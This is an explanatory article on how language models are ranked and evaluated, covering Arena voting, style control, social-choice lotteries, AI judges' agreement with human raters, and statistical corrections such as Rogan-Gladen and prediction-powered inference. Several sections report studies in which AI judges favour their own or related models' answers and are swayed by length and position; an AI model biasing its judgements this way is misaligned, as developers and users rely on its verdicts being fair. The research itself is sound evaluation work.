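| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Grok 4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

The ranks of Qwen-Max and Grok 4 depended heavily on the type of prompt. For prompts with a mix of tags typical of complex coding, Qwen-Max ranked second and Grok 4 last. For a mix typical of creative prompts, Grok 4 ranked first and Qwen-Max ninth. ChatGPT-4o ranked in the top four for every tag.

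The study calculated 100 such intervals, one for each combination of ten models and ten tags. The intervals are marginal, meaning that each one's confidence level applies to it alone and doesn't account for picking out the most striking result. Real prompts tend to have several tags, as with a request for five brand names that had three. The rankings for single tags therefore rely on the assumption that the effects of different tags add up.

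The study also ranked five older models at different prompt lengths, using about 55,000 Arena votes. One version of GPT-4 was clearly first for prompts shorter than 240 tokens. For prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, the votes couldn't separate the models, so any of the five could have held any rank. The models may still have differed in how well they handled long prompts.

More specific rankings are based on fewer votes. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li and colleagues) reduces this problem by assuming that a few underlying abilities explain scores on many tasks. A model's score on a task depends on how much of each ability the model has and how much the task requires. With two abilities, about 80 numbers can describe 30 models on ten tasks, instead of 300 separate scores. But the method may misjudge a model on a task that requires something unusual.

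Arena introduced expert and occupational categories in November 2025. It assigns votes to these categories based on the prompt, so an occupational ranking doesn't necessarily reflect the judgement of people in that occupation. On Scale's chat application, where Gu and colleagues could check users' job titles, legal professionals wrote only 3.7% of prompts about law and policy, and health professionals wrote 11% of those about health. A "legal" ranking based on such prompts would mostly show what people without legal training think of legal answers.

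Even on the same kind of task, professionals may disagree with other users. In 32,535 votes on coding, software engineers gave Anthropic's four Claude 4.5 models higher scores than other people did. Both sets of scores use Llama 4 Maverick as the reference point, so part of the difference could be due to engineers liking Llama less.

### Noise or disagreement?

If A wins 60% of votes, the other 40% could come from people who consistently prefer B, or from people who have no firm preference and might vote differently tomorrow. Asking each person to compare the same models twice can distinguish these explanations. If *m* is A's overall win rate and *v* is the variance between people in their own probability of choosing A, then

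chance that someone votes the same way twice = 1 − 2*m*(1 − *m*) + 2*v*.

| Voters | A's win rate | Same vote twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% |
| Half pick A 84% of the time and half 36% | 60% | 64% |
| 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 60% | 100% |

Two votes from different people would agree 52% of the time in every row, so data with one vote per person can't separate the three cases. Repeated votes from the same person also provide the correlation *ρ* = *v*/(*m*(1 − *m*)), which is needed for clustered standard errors. *ρ* is 0 in the first row, 0.24 in the second and 1 in the third.

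The choice of prompts matters here too. If people see the same two responses again, they may remember their first answer and repeat it. If they write new prompts, someone who always asks about programming might consistently choose the model that is better at programming, even if everyone else would choose the same model on those prompts. A better test has several people judge the same responses and judge some of them again after a delay. HUMAINE gave returning participants new pairs of models to prevent learning effects, so it is poorly suited to this test. Its group adjustments can detect consistent differences between old and young voters, but not between two people of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

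A company choosing between two models can collect more votes and pick the winner if most of the variation is noise. But if people consistently disagree, more votes will only measure the size of each camp more precisely, and the company might do better to offer both models.

### Is style part of quality?

Voters may also disagree about length and formatting, and analysts disagree about whether a ranking should take these into account. On Showdown, a response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred responses that took longer to load. Scale suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought.

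One position is that these features are confounders, which affect votes without making the answer better. A developer can add headings and bold text without improving a model's reasoning. Scale found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their responses through the API, and that controlling for formatting raised their scores. A company that plans to specify its own format has little reason to care about a model's default format.

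The opposing position is that presentation is part of what people value. Even *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024), the post that introduced Arena's style control, accepts that people care about how a model says something as well as what it says. Clear headings can make instructions easier to follow, and someone who uses a chatbot without customizing it has to read its responses at their actual length. For that person, a score adjusted to equal length compares responses that neither model would write.

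Using style control can change which model ranks first. On Showdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first without style control and fourth with it, while GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first. HUMAINE, which has no style control, also ranked Gemini first. The style adjustment explains much of the gap between Gemini's published rankings on the two leaderboards, which a reader might otherwise attribute to their different voters.

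Loading time is the easiest of these features to justify removing, since few people want to wait for its own sake. Removing length is harder to justify, because some people want a full explanation and others a quick answer. Style control estimates one average effect of length for everyone, so it doesn't determine whose taste should count.

### Should there be one ranking?

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. Khalaf and colleagues draw on it to criticise Bradley-Terry rankings. They object that a model can beat every other model head to head and still not rank first, and that adding a copy of one model can change the order of the others.

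Both problems appear in a simple example. Suppose each pair of models gets 100 votes, and A beats B in 55 and C in 82, while B beats C in 90. Because every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks the models by total wins, so A is first with 137 and B second with 135. C's developer then releases an identical model under another name. A gains another 82 wins and B another 90, which puts B ahead by 225 to 219, although A still beats every other model head to head. B has the better average result, but that doesn't help a buyer choosing between A and B.

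An alternative is a maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability of being chosen. The method sets the probabilities so that the chosen model wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. In the example it always chooses A, with or without the copy. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third.

A maximal lottery based on everyone's votes can still neglect a minority. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the win rate in the worst-served group against its toughest opponent. In the first example of this section, where groups X and Y have opposite preferences, choosing A for everyone gives a lowest win rate of 20%, in group Y against B. Choosing A or B with equal probability raises the lowest win rate to 35%, but reduces group X's win rate against B from 80% to 65%.

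Khalaf and colleagues divided Arena's votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divided it among four models. The robust lottery made results better for the worst-served language groups and modestly worse for the best-served ones. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two groups drawn at random preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time. The differences between languages may reflect the voters' tastes or the models' fluency, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which.

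These results support publishing several rankings or a set of good models, especially when people can choose which model to use. If group X can use A and group Y can use B, each gets the model it prefers, which is better than any lottery. Max, a service Arena launched in February 2026, goes further and selects a model for each prompt.

A single ranking has practical advantages, however. A company that must choose one default model has to weigh its users' preferences against each other, and separate rankings leave that weighing to the reader. Splitting the votes also makes each ranking less certain and gives developers more first places to advertise, some of which will be due to luck.

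A single ranking leaves out more when the groups disagree more. Amazon Nova ranked seventh or lower out of ten for every tag, so a buyer would lose little by relying on its overall position. Grok 4 ranged from first to last depending on the prompt, so its overall position is a poor guide to how well it would suit a particular buyer. If one model beats every rival in every group, even a robust lottery always picks that model. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much weight each group should get, and publishing those weights with the ranking would let readers judge whether the weights suit their purpose.

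## How closely do AI judges match human judgements?

Separate rankings for each group of voters or type of prompt require far more votes than one overall ranking, and people vote slowly. An AI judge can produce thousands of judgements an hour. Whether these can replace human votes depends on how often the judge agrees with people and what its mistakes have in common.

### Running an AI judge

A developer gives the judge a prompt containing the user's request, one or two responses, and instructions on what to assess. The prompt can also include the correct answer, if one is known. The developer may ask only which response is better, or may provide a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The instructions also specify the output format, such as "A", "B" or "tie", so that a program can read the result.

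Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, split the judge's task into narrow yes-or-no questions. Their test looks for chatbot behaviour that could make users emotionally dependent, and the judge checks responses for specific faults, such as unprompted flattery. The test has 969 user messages and 3,147 of these checks. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, instead asked two judges for a single mark from 0 to 100 that covered correctness, clarity and several other qualities, and described what each band of marks meant. Narrow questions make the judge's errors easier to find, because good prose could offset a factual error in a single overall mark.

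Developers often run the judge more than once on the same item. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), the judge compared each answer with a reference answer twice, swapping the order of the two texts the second time. It gave 0, 2 or 4 points for no, partial or exact agreement, and the final score was the average divided by 4, so scores of 4 and 2 would give 0.75. Repeating an identical prompt averages out the randomness in a model's word choice but does not remove consistent errors.

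### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items to which the judge and a person give the same label. It can be very misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and the judge each label the same 1,000 responses as safe or unsafe.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 949 | 25 |
| People: unsafe | 25 | 1 |

They agree on 950 responses, or 95%, yet the judge found only one of the 26 that people called unsafe. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce:

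kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Here both sides label 97.4% of responses safe. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.974² + 0.026², or 94.94%, of responses. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In this case it is (0.9500 − 0.9494)/(1 − 0.9494), or about 0.01. If both sides had labelled half the responses safe, the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

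A second judge that catches 90% of the unsafe responses and correctly passes 95% of the safe ones would agree with people on about 94.9% of the same 1,000 responses, slightly less than the judge that missed almost all the unsafe ones. Its kappa would be 0.46. If half the responses were unsafe, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.85 with the same error rates. This makes kappas hard to compare across data with different label frequencies, so it helps to also report how many items of each kind the judge got right.

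Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, tested three AI judges on records of AI agents doing programming tasks. Three people labelled each of 200 runs on four criteria, and the majority decided each label. The table gives each judge's raw agreement with those labels.

| Judge | Read the right files | Followed instructions | Left the system unchanged | Used reasonable resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
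| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 72.0% | 92.5% | 93.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0% | 68.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0% | 70.5% | 74.0% | 48.0% |

All three judges did poorly at assessing whether the agent had followed its instructions. Do and colleagues attribute this to the length of the records, which a judge has to follow from start to finish to decide whether the agent met its goal.

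The 92.5% for unwanted system changes is weaker evidence of a good judge than the 96.5% in the first column, which covers failures to read the right files. In the benchmark's code-writing tasks, Gemini reported unwanted changes in at most 10% of any agent's runs, so a judge that never reported one would have matched Gemini at least 90% of the time on those tasks. Failures to read the right files were far more common.

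Do and colleagues used Gemini as the judge for all four criteria because it had the highest average, 88.6% against Claude's 87.4%. But on unwanted system changes, Gemini made 15 errors in 200 and Claude made 4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They could have chosen the judge separately for each criterion.

### How much do people agree with each other?

An AI judge can't agree with every human expert when the experts disagree with each other. Suppose several experts label items yes or no, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two experts will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. A judge that also agrees with each expert 82% of the time is as good as another expert, although someone who saw only that figure might think the judge was wrong on almost a fifth of the items. Even a judge that was always right would agree with each expert only 90% of the time.

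The highest possible agreement is much lower when people vote on matters of taste. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, even the best possible judge will match only 60% of the votes.

Han and colleagues compared 54 judges with people on 1,994 answers. Three experts marked each answer against a reference as right, partly right or wrong. The average kappa between two experts was 0.801. Han and colleagues first required a judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, and 36 judges passed. Then they calculated

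*z* = (judge's average kappa with the experts − experts' average kappa with each other)/(standard deviation of the experts' kappas).

Twenty-three of the 36 had a *z* between −1 and 1, which Han and colleagues call human-like, and four scored above 1. The highest kappa was 0.813, for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. A judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other if its marks stay close to the consensus, as in the example above. Han and colleagues caution that such a judge might also be oversimplifying difficult cases.

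They needed the second test because correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. In their illustration, a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. That judge could still rank models correctly, but it would fail many answers that people would pass.

The number of judges that passed depends on a somewhat arbitrary cut-off, because with three experts the standard deviation is calculated from only three kappas. Allowing *z* to range from −1.96 to 1.96 raises the number from 27 to 33. The experts had also trained on worked examples and could see a reference answer. People asked which of two condolence letters is better would probably agree much less often, and an AI judge would probably agree with them less often too. Newer or more capable models are not always better judges. GPT-5's chat version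 had a correlation of 0.809 with the experts, compared with 0.880 for Meta's much older Llama 3 70B.

### A judge can be consistent and wrong

Tiwari had nine people mark 300 short answers written by a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Two AI judges that can run on an ordinary computer marked each answer three times.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
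| Correlation with people's average mark | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average size of the error, out of 100 | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average error, counting direction | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama more often gave the same mark when it marked an answer again, but its marks were further from the human ones. Human disagreement can't explain the low correlations, because the correlation between two people's marks averaged 0.967. Subtracting 23 from all of Llama's marks would correct its leniency but leave its correlation with the human marks at 0.275, so the marks would still be a poor guide to which answers were better. The judges were small models and the answers were very weak, so these correlations are little evidence of how larger models would perform. The result about consistency applies more widely, because a model set to choose its most probable word every time will repeat its mark whether or not the mark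 is good.

Agreement between different AI judges has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to rank 26 models by how often they broke the test's rules. Replacing it with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed the order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, including any favouritism towards its own company's models. But all three judges could still overlook the same kind of flattery. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the general objection in its subtitle, "Why Inter-LLM Consensus Is Not Human Alignment". Huang and colleagues also checked their judge against human labels, and an outsider would need to see that comparison before trusting the absolute failure rates.

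### Position and length

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Suppose a judge prefers A in 70% of comparisons when A comes first and in 50% when it comes second. A developer who always put A first would report a 70% win rate. Running every comparison in both orders removes the average advantage of going first and gives a win rate of 60%. Arena's voters also had a position bias, favouring the response on the left in one type of comparison, but a voter who has already judged a pair can't see it afresh in the other order.

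Averaging the results from both response orders can't make a judge reliable if its verdicts depend little on the content of the responses. A judge that always chose the first response would give every model a win rate of exactly 50%. Developers should therefore also report how often the verdict changes when the order is reversed.

Length bias is harder to define, because people often prefer longer responses themselves. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measures it as the difference between a judge's preference for the longer response and people's. Averaged over its criteria, people preferred the longer response 60.2% of the time, and ten of the twelve judges did so more often. When people called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. On the three criteria where length mattered least to people, they preferred the longer response 51%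 to 54% of the time, and all twelve judges favoured it more than they did. The judges seem to have applied a preference for length even to criteria where people mostly ignored it.

Another approach is to rewrite a response and see whether the AI judge's verdict changes. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University that tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o this way. Changing a response's length reversed the verdict 36.6% of the time, and turning it into a comprehensive list did so 39.4% of the time. Some of these reversals may have been correct, since a longer rewrite can add useful content and a shorter one can remove it.

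Raw agreement can hide these biases. Suppose people split 1,000 comparisons between A and B evenly, and two judges each agree with them on 800. The first judge's errors favour A 100 times and B 100 times, so its totals are also even. The second judge's 200 errors all favour A, whose responses are longer, so A wins 700 comparisons and leads by about 147 Arena points.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from four real judges. Skywork lacked the length bias of the other three, and the paper warns that accuracy or correlation with people can hide such differences. Two developers whose judges match people equally well could therefore publish different rankings.

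### Do judges favour their own answers?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* defines self-preference as a judge scoring its own responses higher than others' when people consider them equally good. It found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from other writers'. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, self-preference rose with that ability.

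The second half of the definition matters because a model that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that earlier studies relied mostly on subjective tasks, where it is hard to tell a biased judge from a correct one. Questions with an answer key make this easier.

Suppose an AI judge compares its own answers with another model's on 400 questions where exactly one of the two answers is correct. Its own answer is correct on 300 questions, and it chooses that answer on 290 of them. On the other 100, it wrongly chooses its own answer 40 times. In total, it chooses its own answer on 330 of the 400 questions, or 82.5%. An analyst who assumed that the models were equally good would expect 50% and calculate a bias of 32.5 points. But the judge's answers were correct on 75% of the questions,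 so the excess is only 7.5 points.

Even that excess may overestimate self-preference. The judge answered those 100 questions wrongly, so it probably finds them hard and might choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a baseline for this kind of error. In the example, an analyst could replace the judge's 100 wrong answers with another model's wrong answers to the same questions. If the judge chose those 30 times, only 10 of its original 40 mistakes would count as self-preference. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference stayed statistically significant after Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline.

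Open-ended requests have no answer key, but trusted labels can serve as one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare the scores a judge gives its own responses with "gold" judgements that stand in for the responses' true quality. But the difference between the two doesn't isolate the judge's bias towards its own responses if the judge is lenient with everyone. Tiwari's Llama judge, for example, scored another model's answers, GPT-2's, 23 points too high. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, criticise earlier work for assuming that people and AI judges distribute their ratings in the same way.

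*PRIMEAPE* deals with this by subtracting twice:

self-preference = (judge's preference for its own model's responses − people's preference for them) − (the same difference for unrelated judges).

If a judge chooses its own model's responses 68% of the time and people choose them 58% of the time, the gap is 10 points. If unrelated judges choose them 64% of the time, 6 of those points also appear with unrelated judges, perhaps because the responses are long. The remaining 4 points are self-preference.

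A third method uses pairs of responses that people rated about equally, so the judge's own response should win half the time. Winning 240 of 400 pairs (60%) would be four standard errors above half. The method requires careful ratings, because a few noisy ratings can make two unequal responses look equal.

Results from real judges vary. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* subtracted human scores and the average effect of unrelated judges, and found no significant favouritism in any of three model families. The estimates were tiny, ranging from −0.035 to +0.028 standard deviations.

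*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), on the other hand, had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions, and every model favoured its own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Part of that gap arises because the other judges also moved their own answers up, which pushed the rest down. If every judge favoured itself equally, moving its own answer up by about 1.07 places would produce the reported gap. The judges can't all have been right to favour their own answers, since some of those answers ranked among the weakest. However, the study compared each judge with other AI judges, not with doctors.

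Arena published a comparison with human votes on 30 September 2026 and reported that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them. This increase is relative, so if people chose a model's responses 40% of the time, that model as a judge would choose them 68% of the time. Comparing with human votes accounts for any real advantage that voters can see. It doesn't separate a judge's preference for its own responses from a preference for long responses that other judges share, so the figure isn't directly comparable with *PRIMEAPE*'s measure or with the medical result.

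Keeping a model from judging its own outputs may not be enough to prevent bias. In *Preference Leakage*, Li et al. (2026) found that judges also favour related "student" models, which are trained on text written by another model. They describe this bias as harder to detect than previously known ones. A developer who knows where a model's training data came from can choose an unrelated judge, but outsiders often lack this information.

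### AutoEval, Arena's automatic votes

Arena's AutoEval gives a newly released model a score in under an hour, before enough people have voted on it. It uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes rather than an AI judge with written instructions.

To score a new model, AutoEval takes real prompts from Arena, each with an existing model's response, and has the new model respond to the same prompts. The reward model scores both responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a "soft" vote. If the new response scores 1.5 and the existing one scores 1.1, the new response gets about 0.6 of a win and the existing one gets about 0.4. AutoEval then combines these votes with people's votes on the other models and fits the ranking in the usual way. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough human votes arrive.

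Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained only on earlier votes. The AutoEval ranking correlated at over 0.98 with the human ranking, and most AutoEval scores were well within the confidence intervals of the human scores. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. According to Arena, human votes, like AutoEval, can't separate models within 5 points of each other.

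These are strong results, since a 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes. However, the 90% figure may make AutoEval look slightly more accurate than it is. If it covers every pair more than 10 points apart, all the errors must come from pairs between 10 and 15 points apart, so the accuracy for those pairs would be below 90%.

Training the reward model only on earlier votes was the right way to test it, because it couldn't have learned from people's reactions to the new models. But Arena built the product, designed the test and supplied the human votes, and it earns its money from evaluation. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* quotes the company as saying that the world needs a neutral third party and that Arena is taking on that role. An independent test on votes Arena hadn't used would be more convincing.

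### Why poor predictions of single votes can still rank models well

Arena also reports that its reward model for text predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models used as judges. Arena doesn't give the accuracy itself, and readers can't infer it from the 0.98 correlation, because a judge can mispredict many votes and still rank models correctly.

Suppose a judge matches 65% of individual votes, whichever model wins. If *W* is a model's win rate among people against a fixed set of opponents, the judge will report

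0.65*W* + 0.35(1 − *W*) = 0.5 + 0.3(*W* − 0.5).

| Model | Win rate from people | Win rate from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 57.5% |
| B | 60% | 53.0% |
| C | 50% | 50.0% |
| D | 40% | 47.0% |

The judge gets more than a third of the votes wrong, but with enough comparisons it puts the models in the right order, with a rank correlation of 1. The errors shrink every lead to 30% of its true size, so detecting a lead takes about 11 times as many judgements. AI judgements are usually cheap enough that this doesn't matter.

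Soft votes can avoid the shrinkage. Suppose that for every pair of responses, 60% of people prefer the one from A, and the reward model correctly predicts this. The response it scores higher will match only 60% of individual votes, which is the most any judge could achieve. But if each comparison counts as 0.6 of a win for A, A's win rate is 60%, the same as with human votes. The AutoEval scores could therefore be very close to the human scores even if the reward model often failed to predict individual votes.

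The judge's errors cancel out only if they are of the same kind for every model. If the reward model overrates a new model's style, more soft votes will just make the inflated score more precise. Arena lists keeping up with changing tastes and new models among the difficulties in training the reward model, so a good result on models from mid-2026 may not last without further human votes.

Automatic scores can also correlate highly with true scores across a whole list but rank the top models poorly. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 30 points and the automatic scores have a typical error of 5, the rank correlation will be about 0.98. But if the top ten models' true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same error reduces the correlation among them to about 0.5. AutoEval would then identify the ten best models well but order them poorly, which fits Arena's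 suggestion of using it to draw up a shortlist before a full round of human votes.

When a developer acts on individual judgements, a judge's errors don't cancel out as they can in an overall rate. Suppose a judge screens responses for dangerous medical advice, and misses as many dangerous responses as it wrongly flags safe ones. Its estimate of the overall rate would be exactly right, but the dangerous responses it missed would still reach patients. The developer therefore needs to know how many of the dangerous responses the judge catches, and needs people to label enough of them to measure this.

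## How can a few human labels correct an AI judge?

Developers can use human labels to see how many dangerous responses an AI judge misses. They can also use them to estimate how far the judge's overall score is from the score people would have given, and correct it. The items that both people and the judge have labelled are called the calibration set. For example, suppose people and the judge each pass or fail the same 200 responses from a model.

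| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| People: pass | 90 | 10 |
| People: fail | 30 | 70 |

The judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good responses that it passes, here 90%. Its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad responses that it fails, here 70%. People passed 100 of the 200 responses and the judge passed 120, so this judge is too lenient.

### The bias in a raw score

If people would pass a share *θ* of a model's responses, the judge will on average pass

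*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

The first term counts good responses that the judge passes and the second counts bad ones that slip through. Subtracting *θ* gives the bias:

*p* − *θ* = (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀) − *θ*(1 − *q*₁).

This is the share of responses that the judge wrongly passes minus the share it wrongly fails. It depends on the model as well as the judge, because a weak model produces more bad responses that the judge can pass by mistake.

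| True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | +22 points |
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 points |

The same judge greatly overestimates a weak model's rate and slightly underestimates a strong model's. Its two kinds of error cancel only when the true rate is 75%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

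Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges. Suppose the judge in the example grades another 2,000 responses and passes 60% of them. The corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30/0.60, or 50%.

This estimate has random error from three sources: the judged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. If *n* is the number of responses that only the judge graded, and the calibration set contains *m*₀ bad and *m*₁ good responses, then approximately

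variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁]/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

With *n* = 2,000 and 100 calibration responses of each kind, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.00012, 0.000525 and 0.000225. Dividing their sum by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.00242, so the standard error is 4.9 percentage points and the 95% interval is 50% ± 9.6 points.

An analyst who treated the judge's verdicts as correct would report 60% ± 2.1 points. That interval is much narrower, but it excludes the true rate. Grading more responses with the judge would barely narrow the corrected interval, because most of its uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Even an unlimited number of AI judgements would only reduce its margin to ±8.9 points.

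Lee and colleagues checked the method in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates, using this judge's error rates, 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at all 21 rates. The uncorrected intervals almost never did, except near the true rate where the judge's errors cancel. The simulated judge had the same error rates on the calibration set and the test set, as the formula assumes.

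They also tried the correction on real Arena votes for six older models, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the votes for calibration. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of the random splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, so they could separate only models whose win rates were far apart.

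### Youden's J

The denominator *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 is Youden's *J*, a measure of how well a test separates good cases from bad ones. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, even if that judge passes 95% of outputs. The judge in the example has a *J* of 0.6, so it shrinks every difference between models to 60% of its true size.

Unlike kappa, *J* doesn't change when bad responses become rarer, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The better of the two safety judges in the previous section had a kappa of 0.46 on one set of responses and 0.85 on another, but its *J* was 0.85 on both.

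Because the correction divides by *J*, it also magnifies random error. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, *J* would be 0.2, and the margin in the example would grow from ±9.6 to about ±36 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) therefore recommends reporting *J*, with a confidence interval, beside any corrected score. A low *J* is a reason to make a weaker claim, and a different formula won't necessarily solve the problem.

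### Is the judge worth using at all?

The developer in the example could also ignore the judge and use only the human labels. People passed half of the 200 calibration responses. If those responses were a random sample, the estimated pass rate is 50% ± 6.9 points, which is more precise than the corrected score.

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It ignores the pass rate in the labels themselves, where people passed 100 of the 200 responses. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the human labels alone, assuming unlimited AI judgements. For a model with a true rate of 50%, *J* has to exceed √½, or about 0.71, which means a sensitivity and specificity above 85% each if the two are equal. A judge with 90% for both would beat the human labels for true rates between about 17% and 83%.

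None of the seven judges tested on Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test of instruction-following. A judge's usefulness therefore has to be checked on the specific task.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines both sources of information. It estimates how much the judge overcounts on the labelled responses and subtracts that from the judge's rate on the others:

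estimate = judge's rate on the 2,000 − (judge's rate on the 200 − people's rate on the 200).

In the example, this is 60% − (60% − 50%) = 50%. If the labelled responses are a random sample of the same material, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes the interval wider. You don't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity to use the method.

PPI gives the judge full weight, which is often too much. A refinement called PPI++ rearranges the same formula and adds a weight, *λ*:

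estimate = people's rate on the 200 + *λ* × (judge's rate on the 2,000 − judge's rate on the 200).

With *λ* = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with *λ* = 1, it is the PPI estimate. Suppose people had passed 52% of the developer's sample of 200 responses and the judge had passed 63%. The judge passed only 60% of the other 2,000, which suggests that the sample was better than average by chance. With a *λ* of 0.57, PPI++ lowers the estimate from 52% to 50.3%.

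Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for a fixed *λ* and *m* labelled responses as

variance = *θ*(1 − *θ*)/*m* + *λ*²*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*) − 2*λc*/*m*,

where *c* is the covariance between the human and AI labels, equal to *θ*(1 − *θ*)*J*. The first term is the variance of the human labels alone. The second is the noise that the judge adds, and the third is what its agreement with people removes. The best balance is

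*λ* = [*n*/(*n* + *m*)] × *c*/[*p*(1 − *p*)].

In the example, *c* is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so *λ* is (2,000/2,200) × 0.15/0.24, or 0.57. The three terms sum to 0.00125 + 0.00043 − 0.00085, or about 0.00082, which gives a margin of ±5.6 points.

| Method | 95% interval with 200 human labels |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% ± 2.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% ± 9.6 |
| Human labels alone | 50% ± 6.9 |
| PPI | 50% ± 6.4 |
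| PPI++ | 50% ± 5.6 |

The AI judge makes the 200 human labels as informative as about 303 would be without it. This gain is useful, but far smaller than one might expect from the number of AI judgements.

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that no well-behaved method beats a well-tuned PPI++ for pass-or-fail labels. Maximum likelihood, which fits the true rate and both error rates to all the data at once, does equally well. Untuned PPI can be worse than using the human labels alone. If the judge in the example had a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, PPI's margin would be ±9 points, whereas PPI++ would give the judge a small weight and get ±6.8.

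These guarantees depend on having enough labels to estimate *λ*. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They used 10% of the votes as labels and gave the rest to AI judges. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But by the simple formula for a share, 41 to 49 human votes alone give an interval only about 24 to 26 points wide, so it isn't clear that the judges helped.

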